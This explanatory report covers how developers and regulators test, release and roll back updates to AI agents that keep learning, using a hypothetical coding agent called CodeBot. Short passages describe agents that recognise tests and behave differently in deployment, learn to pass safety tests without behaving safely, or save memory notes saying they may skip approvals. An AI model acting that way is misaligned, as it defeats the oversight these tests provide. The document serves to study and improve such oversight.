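An agent that recognizes a test could pass most of these checks and behave differently in deployment. Tests of conduct also can't reveal a new goal until it affects the agent's behavior. For example, an agent whose goal is to close tickets may behave perfectly until it encounters a bug it can't fix.

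## Deciding whether to release an update, and undoing one

A release gate is the set of tests that an updated agent must pass before it replaces the current one. CodeBot's developers have to decide how many tests to run, which earlier version to compare the update with, and what to do when the results are unclear. They also need a way to undo the update, because some faults will show only after release.

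### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p with 95% confidence, developers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does. With ten-minute coding sessions, 30,000 trials would take 1,000 machines five hours, as long as Cursor's update cycle. At 100,000 live sessions a day, an agent that barely met this standard would still fail ten times a day.

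Showing that an update has hardly weakened an old ability takes similar effort. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same questions, and the new version gains 5% of them and loses another 5%, so accuracy is unchanged. The developers need about 25,000 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy fell by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

Testing an update takes far fewer trials if the old and new versions almost always get the same result. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, calculate how many paired trials it takes to show that a robot's success on an old task has dropped by at most 5 points. In their example, 117 pairs are enough if the update changes none of the outcomes, while a common method that uses only the range of possible scores needs 4,229.

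### Proving safety, or failing to find harm

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares how two release rules handle an update that is really 20 points worse at one kind of task, when the developers will accept a loss of 5 points and their measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The first rule blocks the update only if the tests show with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds 5 points, and it lets this update through 56% of the time. The second, called a non-inferiority test, releases the update only if the tests show with 95% confidence that the loss is no more than 5 points, and it lets this update through less than 0.1% of the time.

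Running fewer tests makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder, so a team that uses the first rule can release more updates by testing less.

In one of their simulations, an update had to perform acceptably on 32 kinds of task, with 512 tests of each. It was 2.2 points worse on one kind, and the limit was 2. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. Releasing this update would have done little damage because it only just exceeded the limit, so the 20-point example is more worrying.

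Developers who use non-inferiority tests don't have to make each test stricter as they add kinds of task, because an unacceptable update is unacceptable on at least one kind, and it passes that kind's test at most 5% of the time. But good updates fail more often as the number of tests grows, because they have to pass all of them. When Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit, it rejected every update, even in a series where further training had raised average accuracy.

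Counting harmful releases doesn't show how often a gate blocks good updates. Ma and Wu measured both in a very simple simulation, where a policy learned ten pushing tasks one after another. With 2,000 trials to check each update, their gate released nothing harmful but missed 60% of the chances to improve, and the policy ended with a success rate of 60%. Training with replay and no gate reached 100% without forgetting. A policy that never changed ended at 31%, and one trained without replay or a gate ended at 28%. Replay may protect a real robot less well than it did in this simulation, but the result suggests fixing the training method before relying on a gate to catch its failures.

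*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working release gate for a 4-billion-weight model that sets its own training tasks. A candidate update must pass four checks on material it was not trained on, and a check that nobody ran counts as failed. To show improvement, the candidate must fix significantly more results than it breaks. If only five results change, all five must be improvements, since luck alone would produce that one time in 32. Its accuracy on each earlier release's test suite may fall by at most 5 points.

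### How permitted losses add up

Suppose CodeBot is updated four times a day, and each version may score up to 0.5 points below the previous one. After 30 days and 120 updates, CodeBot could score 60 points lower even though every update passed its test. Comparing each update with the original version instead would limit the total loss to 0.5 points.

Medical statisticians call this decline bio-creep when it happens in drug trials, where each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one that passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They allowed an update to lose up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), as long as it improved the other.

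They tried six approval policies. The table gives sensitivity for three kinds of manufacturer: one whose proposals slowly get worse, one whose proposals improve and then alternately decline and recover, and one that keeps making large improvements.

| Policy | Slow decline, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Large improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
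| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| The same, with more tests allowed after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing each update only with the previous version allowed a loss of 7 points over about nine approved updates. Comparing only with the original prevented that loss, but did worse when quality rose and then fell, because a version could lose everything gained since the first release and still pass. In a more extreme hypothetical example from Ma and Wu, success on a task goes from 30% to 90% and then to 26%. The final version would pass a check that allows a 5-point drop from the original.

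The last two policies avoid both problems. Under these policies, a candidate is tested against the approved versions from oldest to newest, and testing stops at its first failure. Each round of tests uses part of an allowance for mistakes, and the manufacturer gets that part back after a set time. Under the final policy, the manufacturer can also increase the allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Both policies approve large improvements more slowly than the simpler rules do, so average sensitivity was 1 to 4 points lower.

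After a month of four updates a day, a new version of CodeBot might have to be compared with 120 earlier ones. Ma and Wu's gate instead keeps one reference version for each task. A new version replaces the reference only if the release tests have already shown that it is at least as good. This protects proven gains without adding comparisons with every release, but it doesn't protect gains too small to prove.

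All of this assumes that the test cases stay representative. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, their stricter policy averaged 68.7% sensitivity, less than the 71.2% from never updating. The earlier guarantee holds only if the data keep the same distribution, so *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies what happens when the distribution changes. CodeBot's developers can't count on that guarantee, because its tasks change with every new library. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic policy can control errors forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

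### Using the same tests again

Testing more candidate updates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the limit allowed. Each had less than a 5% chance of passing, but at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced harmful releases to 3.0%. They recommend choosing one candidate on development data, then testing it once on separate data. If it fails, the current version stays, and another attempt requires either new test data or an advance plan for repeated testing.

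Reusing test questions does more damage when earlier results influence later versions. If CodeBot's engineers keep whatever changes raise its score on the same 1,000 questions, they gradually select changes that suit those particular questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual confidence calculations then no longer apply directly, even if the questions stay secret and never enter the training data.

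In practice the damage has often been mild. The same paper cites a study of more than 100 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle, which found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse of a leaderboard. When researchers rebuilt well-known image benchmarks with fresh data, models' accuracy shifted but their ranking mostly held. These results are fairly reassuring for a gate that compares two versions, but less so for a fixed limit, such as complying with fewer than 1% of harmful requests, because that depends on a model's actual score as well as its ranking. They are also less reassuring for an automated loop, which can try far more candidates than a person in a competition.

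There are several ways to make a test set last longer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tells the agent only whether it passed, not its score. Ten pass-or-fail results can form at most 1,024 sequences, few enough to divide one error allowance among them all. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats self-improving agents as ordinary software releases, counts fixes and regressions case by case and never uses its final test set to decide on a release. Ma and Wu draw fresh trials for each attempt and reduce the error allowance each time. By the 120th update, their schedule would raise the number of clean trials required from 30,000 to about 131,000.

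### Releasing in stages

A passed gate still leaves faults that the tests didn't cover, so companies usually expose users to an update gradually. For CodeBot, the sequence could look like this:

1. **Shadow running.** The new version receives copies of live requests, but nobody sees its answers and the software blocks its actions.
2. **A small share of users.** Perhaps 1% of accounts, chosen at random, get the new version. The developers compare them with accounts that still have the old one.
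3. **Wider release.** The share rises to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, with a pause at each step.
4. **Monitoring.** Automatic alarms watch measures outside the reward, such as deleted files, blocked commands and complaints, for each type of user.
5. **Restoring the old checkpoint.** The old version stays ready to run, and the developers decide beforehand which results will bring it back.

Shadow running harms no one, but it works poorly for long tasks. If the new CodeBot would have opened a different file at the second step, the log does not show what would have happened at the third. Research on self-driving cars shows how misleading testing against logs can be. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updated two driving planners on recorded trips. An open-loop test compares the planner's intended path with what the human driver did. A closed-loop test lets the planner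 drive in a simulator, where each decision changes what it meets next.

One planner's final version beat the original on the main open-loop measure in 6 of 12 runs, but scored below the original in closed-loop driving in all 12. A gate based on the open-loop measure would have released the update in those six runs. Open-loop tests, however, reliably caught updates that wrecked a planner. Shadow running probably has the same strengths and limits, so CodeBot's developers should also let the new version finish whole tasks in copied projects.

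The driving study also gives a reason not to release every step of a training series. In one series, the planner's closed-loop score started at 0.53, was down to 0.20 after the sixth update and recovered to 0.38 after the seventh. A company that released every update, rather than judging only the final version, would have put the worst one on the road. A gate could have stopped it if its tests were large enough, but with 56 main scenarios Li and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17.

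The second stage takes time because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 live sessions. At 100,000 sessions a day, collecting them takes a month with 1% of accounts on the new version, three days with 10%, and about seven hours with all of them. If CodeBot changed every five hours, as Composer can, no version would be in use long enough to collect them. Staged release also slows on-policy training, because only the accounts that already have the new version supply usable data.

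A company can save time by releasing fewer of the checkpoints it trains, or by using the fast release cycle only for low-risk actions. It shouldn't rely on users' approval alone to save time, since people in the A/B test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### What restoring a checkpoint does not undo

In *The Frontier Must Grow*, one command switches users back to the release that the current one was trained from. Each release comes with a record of its data, settings and test results. These records matter because the previous release may have the same fault. With a release every five hours, a fault that takes two days to notice may have entered about ten releases ago.

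The old weights bring back the old policy, but much of what the faulty version did remains:

- **Stored memories.** If the faulty CodeBot saved a note that it may skip approvals, the restored one will read that note too. Every memory needs a label with the checkpoint that wrote it, so that the developers can find and review the notes from the faulty period.
- **Data already collected.** Sessions with the faulty version may sit in the training set, the replay store or the logs used to build simulated users. Training on them can bring the fault back.
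- **Actions taken.** The restored agent cannot unsend an email. Code that a customer has merged stays merged, including any security hole, so the company may have to trace the affected projects and warn their owners.
- **Changes in the world.** The old version may not know a library that has come out since. Ma and Wu point out that restoring a checkpoint is no guarantee that it still suits its environment.

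Restoring an earlier version also takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to return GPT-4o to its previous version. A switch that immediately blocks risky actions, whichever checkpoint is running, can limit the damage in the meantime.

### Fleets of robots

Robots in a fleet often run the same checkpoint, so a bad update, unlike a worn joint, can affect all of them at once. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn of such correlated errors in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of robots controlled by models that combine vision and language. They also warn of failures that spread when robots share plans or work in the same space. Because exhaustive testing after every update is impractical, they call for safety-focused regression tests and for monitoring that combines data from the whole fleet.

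Suppose 1,000 robots each handle 500 parcels a day, and an update makes them crush one parcel in 10,000. If the whole fleet gets the update at once, it will crush about 50 parcels a day. If only a trial group of 20 robots gets it, they will crush about one. The trial limits the damage, but the operator may need several days to distinguish the fault from ordinary accidents. The group should include old and new robots from different sites, because an update that works well with new joints may not work with worn ones.

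A robot should change versions only when it is parked with nothing in its gripper, and it needs a local copy of the old checkpoint in case it loses its connection. During the release, robots running different versions will work side by side, so the operator has to test that combination too. The clearest limit on restoring a checkpoint is that it can't undo physical harm, such as a crushed parcel or an injured hand.

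### When every user has a different agent

A gate works only if there is a new version to test. If a million users each have a CodeBot that updates itself once a day, running 300 safety tests on each update would mean 300 million tests a day. Results from tests run before release become less informative as each copy learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay compares this to a half-life, but nobody has measured how fast test results lose their value. Unless the developers switch off learning during repeated tests, the agent can also learn from them, and may learn to pass them instead of learning to behave safely.

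Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a two-part method for testing how an agent changes as it learns, instead of testing every version. They want to know which kinds of behavior an agent can develop, how likely each is, and which one a particular copy is heading toward.

The first part is a sandbox in which many copies live through long simulated histories:

1. The evaluators write the sequence of tasks themselves, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. They can also include attackers.
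2. After each task the agent gets feedback, from fixed rules, simulated people or its own reflection, and learns as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals the evaluators pause the learning and test what the agent can do and what it tends to do.
4. Learning resumes from where it stopped.

Suppose 1,000 copies of CodeBot each go through six simulated months and none becomes unsafe. By the same arithmetic as before, up to about 0.3% of copies could still become unsafe over six months. With a million users, that would be as many as 3,000 unsafe agents, or more if the simulated users are more polite than real ones.

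The second part is a monitor that forecasts later behavior. It is trained on sandbox data to predict an agent's test results from its earlier state and the interactions in between. In live use, it might estimate the chance that one customer's CodeBot will comply with more than 5% of harmful requests a month from now. The developers could then pause that copy's learning before its compliance rate rises that far. The monitor should also report how uncertain its forecast is and flag interaction histories that look like an attack.

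### Two obstacles to forecasting

The first obstacle is sensitivity to small differences, which mathematicians call chaos. If two copies of CodeBot differ by 0.1% on some measure of behavior and the difference doubles every week, after ten weeks it will have grown about a thousandfold, to about 100%. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten weeks. Weather forecasts have this limit too, even though meteorologists know the equations well.

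The second is that the same agent may settle into any of several end states, or attractors. If a user accepts CodeBot's early requests for permission, it may learn to ask before every deletion. If the user finds them annoying, it may learn never to ask, and then get no feedback that would restore the habit. A thousand simulated histories with patient users would all end in the first state, so testers would not see the second.

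An agent can have either problem without the other. One example can show that either problem exists, but no number of good histories can show that it doesn't. Attackers make both problems worse because they can search for the rare inputs that push an agent into a bad state, and the agent may stay in that state after the attack ends.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing agents that are easier to forecast. Some update rules shrink the differences between copies over time. Developers can also limit how much an agent learns before a check, or install circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Rewarding curiosity helps the agent leave a bad end state but makes its path harder to predict.

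### Objections, and how much anyone has tried

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five objections:

- **No general-purpose agent that keeps learning can avoid both obstacles.** They accept that this may be true but say that only experiments can settle it. Their own argument weakens this reply, since experiments can reveal chaos but can't prove its absence.
- **Testing agents before release is already impossible, because users build new ones around the same model.** They agree that this needs better methods, and see their proposal as one of them.
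- **Output filters are enough.** Filters will still catch plainly harmful answers, but may miss behavior that the agent has newly learned, or catch it too late.
- **Testers already explore possible behavior by fine-tuning and attacking models before release.** The aim is similar, but those tests don't use information about what a particular copy goes through later.
- **Older research on online learning tests the system after every step.** That works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general agent that learns separately for each user.

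The third and fifth replies are convincing. The fourth is convincing only if forecasts work, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Their paper contains no experiments and cites one existing example of forecasting, in which Bigelow and colleagues predicted how a language model's behavior changes as evidence builds up within a single session.

Tools for testing agents over longer histories are only starting to appear. *SCLATE* (2026) is a platform that runs unmodified agents through many sessions, keeps each agent's state between sessions and records every model call. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that many memory tests supply a ready-made history, so they cannot show whether an agent learned anything new during the test.

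Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds, which is close to a small trajectory evaluation. The result is discouraging for forecasting, because the agent's conduct collapsed so suddenly that extending the trend from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted it.

Until forecasts improve, a company can limit how much each copy may change from the tested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests such limits, with automatic retesting when a copy exceeds them and a log of what each copy has learned. It does not describe any of these measures as fully developed. For CodeBot, the simplest version would keep each customer's changes in a separate adapter and reset that adapter to a tested state every month, though each reset would also erase any useful habits it had picked up.

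## Meeting the rules for products that go on learning

A company that needs official approval for a product usually tests one version, submits the results and then sells copies of that version. The approval, like a safety test, goes out of date once the product retrains itself on live use, but a new review for every update would make weekly learning impossible. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US reviewers judge a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely unchanged, while AI devices are expected to change.

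One answer is for the regulator to approve changes in advance. The company describes what may change, how it will test each change and which results would block the change, and the regulator reviews this description together with the product.

### The American plan for medical devices

Congress wrote this idea into law in 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for changes that follow the plan. Plans are optional. The agency's current advice for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three parts:

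1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states whether the change will reach every device or only some, and whether software or a person will apply it.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage the data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It sets the scores that a new version must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, against the device without any changes.

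FDA staff named three suitable kinds of change in a January 2025 webinar, *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025): retraining the model to perform better, letting it accept new sources of input, and adapting it to a subgroup of the original patients once there is more data on them. The device must keep its intended use, and staff recommend including only a few changes, each specific enough to test.

One worked example is an imaging system that uses an imaging drug to highlight possible cancers during an examination. Its plan allows retraining for speed as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. If a retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the manufacturer can install it and simply record the change. To use the system with a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

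Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The fixed targets limit bio-creep, and the subgroup comparison protects patients for whom a decline in performance could be hidden by the overall average.

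### Continuous learning, or only planned updates?

The plans can cover both. In the webinar, FDA staff confirmed that the guidance applies to devices whose models update automatically, which they call continuously learning or adaptive AI. They suggested that makers set boundaries on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. Each new version still has to pass the plan's tests. A loop like Composer's, which tests every checkpoint before release, could fit such a plan. The learning CodeBot, whose weights change with each accepted suggestion, would not unless its makers added a test before each change.

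Few manufacturers have a plan of either kind. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) looked at AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two counts used different samples and are hard to reconcile, since 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 combined, but most devices have no plan by either count. Having a plan also doesn't mean that a device learns by itself. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked".

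Cost may be one reason. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It warns that a plan makes the first application slower and more expensive, and that revising the plan later will probably require a new authorization. A manufacturer that can't yet say what its device will need to learn has little reason to pay for a plan.

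The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the kind of model behind most software agents. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how a manufacturer should detect and respond to updates when another company maintains the underlying model, and whether agents need extra oversight.

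The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts this would be easy, because the FDA has in practice been reluctant to make that trade. She points out that under current quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative system may change continuously, or get worse without any identifiable change. The FDA hopes to draft guidance on generative AI within a year, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

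### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's page *Article 43*, exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

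An unplanned change is substantial only if it affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

The Act leaves open how precisely a provider must specify a change in advance. A provider cannot list a model's future weights, but it could specify the source of the data, the training method and the lowest acceptable scores, as in an American plan. That seems a sensible reading, but the article sets no such test.

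Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Suppose the imaging system is used on 100 patients with cancer. The software highlights 90 of the cancers, and doctors find four of the other ten. The hospital's records then list six patients with cancer as healthy, and retraining on those records teaches the software to ignore such cases. The records also make the software's sensitivity appear to be 96% (90 of the 94 known cancers) when it is actually 90%. To detect these errors, the manufacturer needs test cases whose diagnosis doesn't depend on the software, such as patients who had biopsies regardless of what it highlighted.

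Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that builds an agent by further training another firm's model counts as the provider of a new model if that training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. If the original developer trains the model further, it still counts as the same model.

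Few agents that learn from live use will come near that threshold. If each weekly update took 0.1% of the original computing power, the updates would take more than six years to reach a third, even counted together. Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Fan and colleagues ruined their model's ability to do math by writing random noise into one matrix, an edit that takes almost no computing.

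### Software updates in vehicles

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a new model of car. An authority approves the type, and every car sold has to match it. The United States doesn't use this system.

UN Regulation No. 156 sets the rules for changing a car's software after approval. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates. Before each update, it has to work out whether the change affects anything the approval authority approved. If so, the authority decides whether the existing approval still holds or more tests are needed. Identification numbers link the software in a car to its approvals. If an installation fails, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly.

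Regulation No. 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A driving model that a manufacturer retrains at its own data center and sends out to cars fits this definition. Changes that a car made to its own weights on the road would not, because the car receives no package and has no new version number. The regulation doesn't address that case. It also has no equivalent of the change control plan, so a manufacturer can't exempt a change from review by announcing it in advance.

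UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers itself on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general, which the UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on in June. The draft relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and on monitoring in service. Monitoring suits a changing product better than a single test does, but it can reveal a bad update only after cars are using it on the road.

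### Thirty weeks inside the limits, then one change outside them

Suppose the manufacturer of the imaging system retrains it every week on new scans. Its plan requires at least 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on a fixed set of test cases. In week 12, a new version reaches only 88% sensitivity, so the manufacturer is not allowed to install it, and hospitals keep the version from week 11. The other updates pass until week 31, when the manufacturer wants to allow a different dose of the imaging drug.

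The table follows this device in the United States and the European Union, assuming the postponed EU duties already apply. It then applies the same weekly schedule to a lane-keeping system that is eventually used on city streets, and to CodeBot, whose maker decides in week 31 to sell it to employers for rating their programmers.

| Product and rules | Weekly updates within the limits | The change in week 31 |
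|---|---|---|
| Imaging system, FDA | No new submission if the plan covers the retraining and each version passes; the manufacturer records every update | New submission before sale |
| Imaging system, AI Act | No new conformity assessment if the first one covered these changes | New assessment if the dose affects compliance or changes the intended purpose |
| Lane keeping, UN rules | The authority has to consider any update that affects approved functions, even if it was planned | New tests and approval before release |
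| CodeBot, AI Act | No assessment, because writing code is not a listed high-risk use | Full assessment, because rating workers is a listed use |

The imaging system's manufacturer must also follow the EU's medical device rules, which can require approval for a change that the AI Act allows.

The rules leave the largest gap for CodeBot. For 30 weeks, its maker can change how the agent handles customers' code and credentials without showing anyone the results, since the AI Act's provisions on continued learning cover only high-risk systems. The provider of the underlying model has its own duties, but they don't require anyone to approve each CodeBot update. In week 31 CodeBot's purpose changes and the full set of duties applies, even if the weights are the same as in week 30.

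### When each user's copy learns separately

All these rules are easiest to apply when everyone gets the same update. IMDRF most directly addresses updates that differ between users, distinguishing global changes from local ones for a single hospital or patient. It notes that some countries may not allow local changes at all, and asks manufacturers to consider carefully how local and global changes interact. If 500 hospitals each have their own version of the imaging system, one global update creates 500 new combinations, and a test on the manufacturer's own copy covers none of them.

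The gaps are wider for general-purpose agents. The AI Act doesn't specify whether a million copies of CodeBot that have each learned from a different customer are one system or a million, and it is unclear who has modified them. A customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A customer whose ordinary corrections retrain the agent past its limits may therefore have taken on those duties without knowing it, though it would be odd to hold a company responsible for training that it neither designed nor could see.

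The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, in which regulators can watch a model's behavior as it changes. This would work better for a single shared model than for a million private ones. Regulators would also need access to customers' sessions or to test results they can trust.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to write. A companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include validated deployment, auditability and runtime assurance, which are all relevant to an agent that changes in use. The document describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it creates no duties for CodeBot's maker.

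CodeBot's maker could still borrow the medical approach and write down what each customer's adapter may learn, which tests it must pass and when the maker will reset it. No regulator requires such a plan for a coding agent, but a customer could ask for one in the contract.
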